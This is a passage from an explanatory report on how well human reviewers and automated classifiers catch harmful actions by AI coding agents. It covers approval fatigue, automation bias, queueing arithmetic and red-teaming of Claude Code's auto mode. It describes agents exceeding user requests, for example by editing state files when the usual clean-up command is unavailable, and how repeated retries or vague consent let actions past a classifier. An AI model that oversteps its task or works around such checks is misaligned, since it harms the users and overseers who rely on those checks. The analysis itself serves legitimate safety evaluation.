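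As evidence about review, this study is weaker than Chen and Stratton's. It doesn't separate review from the design and planning that also go into turning code into a release, and it covers only work in public projects. Its strength is that it also tracks how much people use the software after release. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, but new apps as a group attracted no more use in their first three months than before. If users ignore most of the additional software, delaying it for review deprives them of less than the lines of code would suggest.

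### Adding reviewers

How much another reviewer shortens a long queue depends on which items each reviewer can check. Suppose two reviewers can each check ten items an hour, and 16 items arrive each hour. If either reviewer can take any item, waiting and review together take about 17 minutes on average. If each can check only the part of the program they know, and the items divide evenly, the average is 30 minutes. If 9.6 of the 16 items concern one reviewer's part, the average rises to about 1.6 hours, although the other reviewer is idle for more than a third of the time.

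Code review seems to be closer to the divided case. Woodruff reports that in the November data, people who already knew the code did 82.8% of the reviews. Woodruff concludes that a firm's review capacity depends on how many of its people understand each part of the system, and that money can't quickly buy more of them. Pipeline Mag quotes a junior engineer from Chen and Stratton's interviews whose project had a single approver, a senior engineer who could look at the junior's work about once a week. Hiring five more engineers wouldn't shorten that queue until the firm allowed one of them to approve changes.

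The 82.8% figure measures whom firms choose as reviewers, though, not how well others would review. A reviewer new to the code might be slow for a month and adequate afterwards. Firms can also move developers from coding to reviewing, as those in the study did. This helps on both sides of the formula, because a developer who is reviewing adds capacity and submits no new code. In the August version, Chen and Stratton found no significant change in the number of engineers, so existing staff probably did most of the additional reviewing.

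### Better drafts and smaller changes

Pipeline Mag argues that firms that add reviewers may be addressing the wrong cause. After firms adopted agents, the average pull request did not grow, but reviewers requested nearly twice as many changes on each one, which suggests that the drafts were worse.

Worse drafts can greatly increase the time items spend in review. By the queueing formula, if the reviewer who checks ten items an hour gets eight new ones, an item spends 50 minutes in review when 8% of submissions come back and 2.5 hours when 16% do. Chen and Stratton measured something slightly different from the share of items that return, but a doubling of that share would be enough to cause a serious queue by itself.

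The number of pull requests matters too, since firms in the November version had 35.7% more of them to review. Adding reviewers shortens a queue whatever its cause, but better drafts shorten it without using up the time of the few people who know the code. Woodruff recommends that developers generate half as much code and read it themselves before asking anyone else to.

Woodruff also recommends smaller changes. This advice is based on experience, not measurements, but the arithmetic partly supports it. Splitting eight six-minute items an hour into 16 three-minute items leaves the amount of reading the same and cuts the average time for each piece from 30 minutes to 15. However, if working out what each piece is for adds a minute, the reviewer can check only 15 pieces an hour while 16 arrive, and the queue grows without limit. Small changes help when a reviewer can understand each one by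 itself, but cutting a large change into arbitrary pieces can lengthen the delay.

### Limiting intake

A deployer can also let less work into the queue. Near full capacity, this can raise profit even though the agent produces less. With 18 quotes an hour and the careful clerk, the furniture company makes $5.70 per quote after mistakes and checking, or about $103 an hour. If it turned away one request an hour, the average wait would fall from 30 minutes to 20 and profit would rise to about $114 an hour, because the refused quote would have cost more by delaying the others than it earned.

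Skipping the check on the eighteenth quote would also help, but less than refusing the work. The company loses $5 on average on an unchecked quote, which leaves $109 an hour. That assumes it picks the quote at random. If it could pick one that was almost certainly right, skipping the check would be better than refusing the work.

Most deployers can easily impose such a limit because they control the agents. They can stop an agent from starting new tasks whenever more than a set number of its outputs are waiting for review. An academic conference has a harder problem because anyone can submit a paper.

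The ACM Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC) is one of the main conferences in theoretical computer science. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* sets out the rules its programme committee adopted for 2027 and the reasons for them. AI tools let people write papers on important open problems without understanding the problem or the field. The committee feared a flood of submissions, more mediocre papers, and talks by authors who couldn't answer basic questions. The 2025 and 2026 conferences each received about 800 submissions.

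Each author may now appear on at most five submissions. Papers carry their authors' names and are public from the start, which the committee hopes will discourage rushed drafts. Authors must also send a video in which at least one of them explains the work. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, it should last 20 to 30 minutes and show the speaker. AI may help with the slides but not give the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

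Even with these rules, STOC listed 1,665 submissions in early November 2026, about twice as many as in either of the previous two years. The committee had expected 1,200 to 1,600, or perhaps many more if it did nothing. Fewer papers may have gone on to review, because the list predates the video deadline and papers without a video count as withdrawn. No one knows how many papers would have been submitted without the rules.

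A limit of five papers per author affects only people who would have submitted more. If AI helps a thousand people write one additional paper each, the limit stops almost none of those papers. ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, tried to deal with this in its 2027 rules, which allow established authors 20 papers each but allow only one from anybody who has never published at a major conference in the field. STOC's committee nevertheless puts ICLR's 2027 submissions at 60,000, up from 20,000 a year earlier. The stricter limit also turns away good work by newcomers.

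The video may prove more useful than the limit. Authors must spend time making one for every submission, and AI can't save most of that time. The videos also take little of the committee's time. If its 99 members divided all 1,665 videos among themselves, each would have about seven hours to watch. A software firm could similarly ask developers to explain to a colleague the code their agents wrote. Asking the agent for the explanation would not limit intake in the same way, because generating one takes almost no time or money.

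STOC also differs from a software team's queue in that its reviews have a fixed end date. In its call for papers, STOC promises authors a decision by 1 February 2027, three months after the submission deadline, so the committee can't let papers wait longer when more arrive. Each of the 99 members would take charge of about eight papers if there were 800, but has almost 17 with 1,665. Outside reviewers and AI tools can take on some of the work, but otherwise each paper gets less attention.

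## What human reviewers catch when the volume rises

When reviewers receive more outputs than they can read carefully, either the queue grows or they give each item less attention and their detection rate falls. An experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026 produced the careless clerk's detection rate of 13.6% and also measured how detection changed as testers saw more prompts.

### Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers

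Anthropic hired the testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the prompt's text had changed.

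The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, while Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also counted the commands on which the testers and the classifier disagreed, and those counts determine the rest of the table.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

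A second check is most useful when it catches what the first one misses. Here, testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. Using both checks would have raised the detection rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Detection also fell as a session went on. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This looks like *approval fatigue*, the decline in a reviewer's attention after many requests for approval. Some of the fall may have a different cause. Testers who click quickly get through more prompts, so careless testers may be overrepresented after the fiftieth.

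Fatigue explains only a small part of the result. If testers had kept stopping 17% of the dangerous commands, as they did early on, they would have stopped about 179 instead of 143. Five out of six people approved the dangerous command even when they had seen few prompts before it.

Anthropic published these figures when it announced that, a week later, the classifier would replace manual approval as the default on most of its plans. It had a commercial interest in the change, since business customers who use the classifier produce about 25% more pull requests. It also tested the classifier on clearly dangerous commands, which it is built to block. Anthropic did not report how many harmless commands the testers refused, so the comparison covers only one of the two kinds of error.

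With 1,053 testers, the 13.6% figure has a margin of error of only about two percentage points. The bigger limitation is still that the testers weren't protecting their own work. Developers have more to lose, but they also have deadlines and perhaps hundreds of prompts a day.

Anthropic also has some evidence from real work. It had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged. Among the manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of the sessions that used the classifier. However, users chose their own mode, and the monitoring may flag different kinds of session in each, so the gap could reflect who uses manual approval and for what.

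Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That advice makes sense only if people are much more careful when they know the stakes are high, which the experiment did not test.

### What an approval rate can show

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code's users approved 93% of permission prompts, and its August announcement put the figure at 97%. Anthropic suggests that many users approve by reflex. That may well be true, but the approval rate can't establish it. If one command in 200 is harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99.5% of commands, only slightly less than the 100% approved by a reviewer who never looks.

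OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has an automated reviewer that checks any action reaching outside a restricted workspace. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the reviewer approves around 99% of these actions. Boredom can't explain the high rate, so most of the actions are probably harmless. Claude Code's users refuse a larger share of the actions they review, 3%, though they see different actions.

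The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes before starting work. Anthropic thinks this is because people scrutinise plans more closely than single commands. That is plausible, because plans are written in ordinary language and come up much less often. But a user can also reject a plan over a matter of taste, such as the choice of design, so the 39% doesn't measure how many dangers users catch. Approving a plan would not have saved PocketOS either, because nobody had planned the deletion.

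Users can also stop approving each action but continue to supervise. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Yet the experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. Interrupting works only if the user notices in time, which is unlikely with a deletion that takes nine seconds. Users also most often interrupted to supply technical context or a correction, which doesn't necessarily involve any danger.

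Other users have stopped the prompts without necessarily watching. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. Most of these rules allowed any program in a general-purpose language such as Python, which in practice allows almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all prompts off. The 97% figure covers only the prompts that users still see.

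*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with how agents handle files, and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had set the agent to run everything without asking, often to avoid hundreds of approval prompts in a session.

The time a reviewer spends on each item is better evidence than the approval rate. ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023) reported that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A program picked out claims in which the treatment didn't match the insurer's list for the diagnosis, and the doctors signed the denials in batches. Cigna disputed the report, saying the process speeds up payments and happens only after patients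 have been treated.

At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of doctors' time. Reading each file for three minutes would take 15,000 hours. No doctor can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so the review time shows rubber-stamping, which a 97% approval rate alone can't. Tiredness needn't be the cause, since a process that lets doctors sign claims in batches isn't designed for them to read each one.

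Long review times are harder to interpret because they may include time spent in a queue. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests in public software projects in 2025. Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, the median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, and the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Comments on the code fell by 22% between the first tenth of their reviews and the last.

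Yu and colleagues think the reviewers were growing used to agents' work and inspecting it less. Two findings support this view. Approval of pull requests written by people fell in the same projects over the same period, so reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient. The rise in approval of agents' pull requests also tracked each reviewer's own experience more closely than the date, which would be unexpected if better agents were the whole explanation.

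However, Yu and colleagues did not measure the code's quality, and better code needs fewer comments. Reviewers with months of experience may have learned to give agents clearer tasks. Chen and Stratton found the opposite in firms that adopted agents, where reviewers wrote more comments on each pull request.

### Why people miss harmful outputs

Reviewers miss harmful outputs partly because such outputs are rare, and people who almost never find anything stop looking sooner. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in cluttered images, a task similar to screening luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in 100 did.

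This *rare-target effect* means that the detection rate d in the break-even rule depends on the harm rate p. When an agent improves, the same check is worth less because there are fewer bad outputs to catch and the reviewer misses a larger share of them. If an agent improves from one bad output in ten to one in 100, and its reviewer's detection rate falls from 84% to 70% as in the experiment, the reviewer catches a twelfth as many bad outputs as before. If the detection rate had stayed at 84%, the reviewer would have caught a tenth as many.

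Rarity can't explain all of Anthropic's result, because Wolfe and colleagues' volunteers still found most of the rare tools. The volunteers also knew exactly what they were looking for, whereas a tester who sees an unfamiliar command has to work out what it does before judging whether it's dangerous.

People did much better in a study where the problems were common and clearly described. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond the user's request. The 34 participants who had to approve or block every action blocked those seven 59.6% of the time. Thirty of them approved the most innocent of the seven, a call to the airport to confirm a flight. Excluding that call, the block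 rate was about 68%.

Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the amount of money or the recipient, but prompts from coding agents often show only a command. As *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* points out, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains, which even a careful reviewer can't judge from the prompt. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who use coding agents, cites earlier research showing that people often don't understand permission requests and pay less attention to warnings they have seen repeatedly.

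Hospitals have dealt with repeated warnings for decades. Prescribing software warns doctors about allergies and dangerous drug combinations, and *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of such alerts across the studies it reviewed. Overriding is often right, since many alerts don't matter for the particular patient, but the useful alerts come in the same form as the useless ones.

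*Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue* (Ancker et al., 2017) examined what made American primary-care clinicians ignore reminders. Each additional reminder during a patient's visit made them about 30% less likely to accept one, and they accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats. Ancker and colleagues found no evidence that a heavy workload alone had this effect, or that clinicians tired of a new alert over time. If the same is true of people reviewing AI agents, removing repetitive prompts should help more than reducing the reviewers' workload.

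Another cause is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestion even when it is wrong. *From Delegation to Action Approval* cites an experiment in which programmers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, but were more likely to believe their code was secure.

AI agents can strongly influence experts too. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin ran a randomised trial at Anthropic in which 50 professional analysts spent about an hour working with Claude Code to estimate the effect of a fictional farm advice programme and recommend whether to expand or end it. Four steps of the analysis each had two defensible methods, and a coin flip decided which one the agent would favour. The agent had to argue for it honestly. The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, but more than half later called the recommendation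 more their own than the agent's. Only 15% mentioned the agent when they explained their choices.

Neither method was wrong, so this isn't automation bias in the strict sense. An analyst with no strong view loses little by taking reasonable advice. But if the agent had favoured one method because of a flaw in its training, these analysts would probably have followed it just as readily. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. This matters little for the main result because the effect was so large, at 86% against an expected 50%.

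### A model in which more review lets more harm through

If each prompt uses up some of a reviewer's attention, asking about more actions could make the whole check worse. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, turned this idea into a simulation. A program gives each of an agent's actions a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a threshold run at once, and the rest go to a reviewer, whose chance of catching a dangerous one depends on how many actions they have already reviewed:

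r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 · max(0, ℓ − C))

Here ℓ is the number of reviews so far and C is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to the 25th review. Each review after that lowers the chance of catching one by two percentage points, to 80% at the 35th review, 60% at the 45th, and 20% at the 65th, where it stays.

Turan ran the model on 125 actions chosen to be hard to judge, and had labelled 83 of them as needing approval or a block. Lowering the threshold sends more actions to the reviewer. Dangerous actions can get through because the program lets them run or because a tired reviewer approves them. The best threshold lets the fewest dangerous actions through in total.

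| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at the best share | Dangerous actions that get through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Whether the program should escalate almost everything depends on whether the reviewer is assumed to tire. With fatigue and a reviewer capacity of 25, escalating everything lets 57% of dangerous actions through, compared with 42% when the program escalates only the riskiest 64% of actions. When Turan scored the program without fatigue, counting a missed catastrophe as 50 times as bad as a needless question, escalating almost everything scored best.

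This is a simulation, and Turan acknowledges that the result follows directly from assuming that reviewers tire. No one measured the two-point decline or the 20% floor, and the simulated reviewer never recovers, even overnight. The labels are also partly a matter of opinion, since three simulated reviewers with different attitudes to risk reached an agreement score of only 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

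The least realistic assumption in Turan's model is that a fresh reviewer catches every dangerous action. Anthropic's testers caught about 17% early on and 5% after 50 prompts. Suppose a reviewer catches 17% in the first 50 actions and 5% in the next 50, that 12 of an agent's 100 actions are dangerous, and that a program ranks ten of those 12 among the 50 riskiest. A reviewer who sees only those 50 catches 1.7 dangerous actions on average, while one who sees all 100 in random order catches 1.3. Reviewing everything is still worse, as the model predicts, but either way the reviewer misses more than ten of the 12 on average. For such a reviewer, choosing a better threshold matters much less than finding out why a fresh reviewer catches so little.

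### Whether overseeing agents erodes the skills it needs

Turan's reviewer loses attention over a day's work. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing agents also slowly erodes the skills a reviewer needs. The idea goes back to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who described an "irony of automation" in 1983. The more an automated system does, the less its operators practise, and the less prepared they are for the rare emergency that still needs them.

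Mitchell and colleagues apply this to agents. Agents may take irreversible actions, so somebody must judge those actions while the agent runs. That person is usually the user, who is also trying to get other work done. To judge an action, they need to understand the task and keep track of what the agent has done so far, but people gain that understanding by doing the work that the agent now does for them. Over time, users come to rely on shortcuts, such as treating an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do, or assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests.

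They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate agents on signs of users' approval. If tired users approve any output that sounds confident and is easy to skim, training may reward agents for producing such output, which would make careful review even harder.

One objection is that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks for permission to act, often in the middle of a long task. Agents are also changing faster than people can learn their weaknesses. Another objection is that better explanations and logs would solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these would help, but explanations can be wrong, and people tend to trust a system more when it offers them. A better interface also can't help someone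 who has been approving requests for hours.

The third objection is that better-aligned agents will make human review unnecessary. They answer that this depends on future progress, while laws and safety policies already require human oversight. That gives deployers a reason to keep human review for now, but it doesn't show that the reviewers will do it well.

The argument is stronger on short-term attention than on lasting loss of skill. This position paper has no experiment of its own, and its evidence for lost skill comes mostly from people who used automation to do their work, for example to write essays. Reviewing may be different, because a developer who reads an agent's code closely still practises reading code, though not writing it. Testing the claim directly would require giving the same reviewers the same planted errors a year apart. A cautious deployer can have reviewers regularly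 do some of the work without AI, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend, though this takes them away from the queue.

### Do the remedies work?

Yan's study tested two ways of asking reviewers fewer questions, the most obvious remedy, and neither made people catch more. In one group, a model let eight of the 18 actions run and asked the participant about the other ten, including all seven that went too far. These participants spent about 12 seconds on each prompt, compared with eight in the group asked about all 18. They still blocked only 53.9% of the actions that went too far, slightly less than the other group.

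A third group set their own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. Their prompts fell from 18 to an average of 10.9, but they blocked only about 40% of the excessive actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and they approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about.

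The group that set rules approved 133 of its 245 excessive actions, although it was asked about only 199. If it had been as strict as the group that approved everything by hand, it would have approved about 99. The result therefore can't be explained by the rules having already dealt with the actions people felt strongly about, leaving only the ones they would approve anyway. Perhaps setting a rule made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk. Yan placed some later recruits only in the group that set rules, so the comparison isn't fully random.

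The whole session took about 11 minutes, so hardly anyone had time to tire. The study shows that fewer prompts don't automatically make people more careful, but it can't show whether fewer would help somebody who faces hundreds a day. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often with OpenAI's automated reviewer, but they don't measure whether users judge the remaining requests any better.

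Planting known errors helps estimate the detection rate and may also keep reviewers alert. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a deployer could give reviewers who miss errors a break, a different task or retraining. They haven't tried it, but Anthropic's experiment in effect planted one error for each of 1,053 people, and it revealed a weakness that a 97% approval rate could not. Planted errors also make bad outputs more common, which should weaken the rare-target effect.

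A small test gives little information about one person, however. A clerk who actually catches 80% of errors will usually find anywhere from 12 to 19 out of 20 planted ones. The deployer must also make sure that approving a planted error has no real effect, as Anthropic did by changing only the text. Planted errors take up reviewers' time, too. If the furniture company added one fake quote for every 20 real ones, the clerk would have 18.9 quotes an hour to read instead of 18, and the average wait would rise from 30 minutes to about 55. Mitchell and colleagues add that managers may use the results to judge employees, who would then concentrate on spotting the fakes.

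Yu et al. and Mitchell et al. both recommend rotating reviewers, but neither tested it. Anthropic's figures suggest that rotation would have a limited effect on permission prompts, since detection would have been around 17% instead of 13.6% if every tester had stopped before getting tired. Rotation could help more where reviewers are good when fresh and bad when tired, as in Turan's model. In code review, rotation also takes work away from the people who know the code.

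The last remedy is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI's answer. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this to prevent anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. But in a trial by Herdağdelen and colleagues, even after analysts had taken a side on a method, the agent's preference raised their chance of switching by 53 percentage points. This isn't a direct test of the remedy, because taking a side during a conversation is a weaker commitment than writing down an answer before seeing the agent's. Still, it suggests that a first judgement won't last long if the reviewer then discusses the question with the agent.

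A written first answer would still be useful as a record. Most of the analysts didn't mention the agent's influence afterwards, but a deployer with both answers can see how often and in which direction reviewers change their minds. The remedy makes no sense for a single command, because the user has no answer of their own to compare it with. It also removes much of the time the agent saves. If pricing a quote from scratch takes the clerk 15 minutes, doing so for one quote in 20 raises the average time per quote from 3 minutes to 3.6. The clerk can then handle fewer than 17 quotes an hour while 18 arrive, so the queue grows without limit. Doing it for one quote in 100 would keep the average wait to about 49 minutes.

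## Automated checks that run before an action

A program answers in seconds and doesn't tire after fifty prompts, as a human reviewer can. The classifier that Anthropic compared with paid testers is part of *auto mode*, a Claude Code setting that uses a second AI model to check the agent's actions instead of asking the user.

### What the classifier sees and what it blocks

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic withholds everything the agent writes about its own work, so that the agent's arguments can't lead the classifier to a bad decision. Otherwise, an agent that wrongly believes it owns a folder would pass that mistake on to the classifier.

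Anthropic also withholds from the classifier whatever the agent's tools return, such as the contents of files and web pages. This protects the classifier from *prompt injection*, in which somebody hides instructions to an AI system in material it will read. A separate program scans what the tools return and warns the agent if it looks suspicious.

As a result, the classifier sometimes lacks a fact it needs. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that ID, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked it up or made it up. When Anthropic also gave the classifier the agent's messages and the tools' results, it did worse on cases in which the agent had exceeded its instructions. When the classifier had only the commands, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

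In March 2026 the classifier had more than twenty rules for what to block. They covered irreversible losses (such as mass deletion of cloud storage), sending data to outsiders, weakening security (such as switching off logs), and changes that affect other people's work or skip its review. An action that matches a rule can still go ahead if the user authorised it, but a question such as "can we fix this?" doesn't count as permission.

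Most of the misses Anthropic examined happened at this last step. The classifier recognised the danger but accepted vague consent. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history.

Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the product's documentation as of late November 2026, describes a stricter test. To approve a blocked action, the user must name the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as which line of work the agent would overwrite. The approval normally covers one action. The list of blocked actions has grown to about 45 entries, including merging a pull request that no human has approved.

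In March the classifier blocked agents from pushing changes directly to a project's main branch, which bypasses the pull request and its reviewer. By November it allowed this by default, so a team that wants to prevent it must set up its own branch protection.

The classifier would probably allow the deletion of customer records more than seven years old, because the user asked for it. It compares an action with the request, so it offers little protection against a bad request.

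### A quick check followed by a slower one

The classifier works in two stages. In the first, the model answers only yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. Most actions pass and run at once. If the first stage flags an action, the model looks at the same material again and reasons step by step before deciding.

If the first stage takes t1 seconds, the second takes t2, and a share q of actions goes on to the second, then

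average delay = t1 + q·t2

Anthropic's post doesn't give times, so the figures here are invented but plausible. If a fast check takes 0.3 seconds and sends 8% of actions to a slow check that takes 5 seconds, the average delay is 0.3 + (0.08 × 5) = 0.7 seconds. A hundred actions would wait 70 seconds in total, compared with more than eight minutes if every action went through the slow check. Ninety-two of them would wait 0.3 seconds each, and the other eight would wait 5.3 seconds each.

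With these figures, a first stage saves time unless it sends more than 94% of actions to the second. Keeping the detection rate high is harder, because a harmful action that the first stage lets through never reaches the second. The combined detection rate is the first stage's rate multiplied by the share of the harmful actions it flags that the second stage also blocks. Anthropic therefore made the first stage overcautious, as its March figures show.

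| | False alarms (10,000 ordinary actions) | Misses (52 real actions beyond the user's request) | Misses (1,000 artificial data leaks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms. It also lets through about 11% of the real harmful actions that the first stage had stopped, although that is only five or six cases.

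Suppose ten of an agent's 10,000 actions are harmful. Adding the second stage spares about 810 harmless actions but lets about one more harmful one through, so it is worthwhile unless a miss does more harm than about 780 false alarms. If a false alarm only makes the agent try again, at a cost of five cents, 780 of them cost $39, far less than losing a live database. But the first stage alone blocks 8.5% of harmless actions, so an agent doing harmless work would collect twenty blocks in about 235 actions, and the program would keep interrupting the user. A deployer could reasonably use both stages for most work and send any deletion that the first stage flags straight to a person.

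OpenAI's Codex uses automated checks before it asks a person. It works in a *sandbox*, where the operating system limits which files and network addresses a program can reach. In an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's own use from Trębacz and colleagues, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. An AI reviewer examined the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and asked the user about the other three. If a person took ten minutes to answer each request, approving all 720 actions by hand would add 120 hours of waiting, while answering three questions would add half an hour.

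Automated checks also use computing power. Each of auto mode's checks processes part of the conversation again, although the second stage can reuse most of the first stage's work. In August 2026, Anthropic stopped charging individual and team subscribers for this and now bears the cost itself, so c in the break-even rule fell to zero for those subscribers. According to the November documentation, Anthropic's servers can also run the check as part of the agent's ordinary requests, which removes the separate charge for other customers.

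### When the program asks the user

A blocked agent receives the reason and an instruction not to get around the block. Claude Code asks the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. At a false alarm rate of 0.4%, harmless work would take about 5,000 actions to reach twenty blocks. Frequent blocks usually mean that the classifier doesn't know enough about the company's systems, according to Anthropic, though they could also mean that the agent is repeatedly trying something harmful.

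Without a limit on attempts, a harmful action would eventually get past an imperfect check. If the classifier missed 17% of harmful attempts and each attempt were independent, at least one would get through 43% of the time in three tries and 84% in ten. Real attempts at the same action are probably too similar to be independent, so the true figures should be lower.

In March, Claude Code stopped unattended runs that reached the limit, because there was nobody to ask. According to the November documentation, Claude Code now refuses the action and lets the agent keep working. A false alarm no longer ends an unattended run, but the agent can also keep trying.

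The program refuses an action if the server returns no verdict. It also stops an agent from deleting an important folder, such as the user's home folder, if the user doesn't answer a prompt within two minutes. Railway's veto window instead lets a deletion go ahead if nobody responds. A timed prompt that ends in refusal is safer for an unattended agent, which can do other work while it waits.

### Harder cases

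The 17% miss rate comes from Anthropic's own staff. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on much harder cases eleven days after its release. They wrote 128 requests that made the user's aim clear but left open how much the agent could change or how much risk it could take. The agents responded with 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode let through 81% of those that went too far.

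Part of the problem was that 37% of the actions were edits to files inside the project, which auto mode allows without sending them to the classifier. When the usual command for a clean-up task was unavailable, agents often edited the files that record the system's state, which had much the same effect. Auto mode missed 92.9% of the excessive actions on clean-up tasks.

The classifier also missed 70% of the excessive actions among the 160 it examined, and raised false alarms on 32% of the acceptable ones. Ji and colleagues point out that this doesn't contradict Anthropic's figure, because the two tests used different kinds of work. A deployer whose staff give vague instructions should expect results closer to Ji and colleagues' than to Anthropic's.

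Anthropic has since changed some of what Ji and colleagues tested. The classifier now uses a newer model by default. Edits to certain protected files, such as a project's version history and the agent's own settings, now need the classifier's approval. The classifier also receives a list of unsaved changes before a command that could discard them runs. Ordinary edits inside the project still don't go through it.

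Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI systems for safety, examined auto mode in a two-week pilot by inserting artificial failures into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the systems it protects, and reports that the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

On the cases Apollo Research had kept secret from Anthropic, the improved classifier caught about half of what the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of what the old one had caught. The changes therefore seem to work on new cases too. All the cases were deliberately malicious, so the 7% miss rate is not an estimate for ordinary work.

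Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes two tradeoffs in any check of this kind. Blocking a risky change as soon as the agent writes it stops some work that would never have caused harm, but waiting until the agent runs or publishes the change leaves fewer chances to catch it. Giving the checker more information helps it decide, but makes it slower and more expensive and can expose it to hidden instructions.

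### The comparison of real sessions

Anthropic compared flagged sessions and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. Harm counted as serious if it scored at least 7 on a scale from 0 to 10, where 7 is the level of deleting rows from a live database. The model that graded the harm also graded how explicitly the user had requested the action. The gap remained at every severity level Anthropic tested.

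Both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many harmless sessions the monitoring flags. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, 60 of which did serious harm, and the monitoring flagged all 60. If it flagged 950 manual sessions and 2,500 auto mode sessions in total, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes were equally safe.

Users may also choose different modes for different work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), Anthropic's collection of customer accounts, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who uses auto mode for ordinary work but checks every action by hand on live systems. If many users do this, manual sessions have more opportunities for serious harm, which would make auto mode look safer than it is.

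However, Vorwerck reports that Claude Code works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the old default, so a session in auto mode may include more work and more chances for something to go wrong.

The sessions came only from accounts that let Anthropic use their data, which probably excludes many companies with sensitive systems. Assigning the mode at random and counting harm in all sessions would avoid most of these problems. For now, the comparison is weak evidence that auto mode prevents more harm than manual approval.

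### A filter without a guarantee

The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, distrusts AI-based protection against prompt injection because it is not deterministic, meaning the same input can produce different answers. It is hard to measure how often this happens. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), a study of Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models as code reviewers, repeated its test of the Opus model twenty times and could show only that the model's verdict changes less than about 16% of the time.

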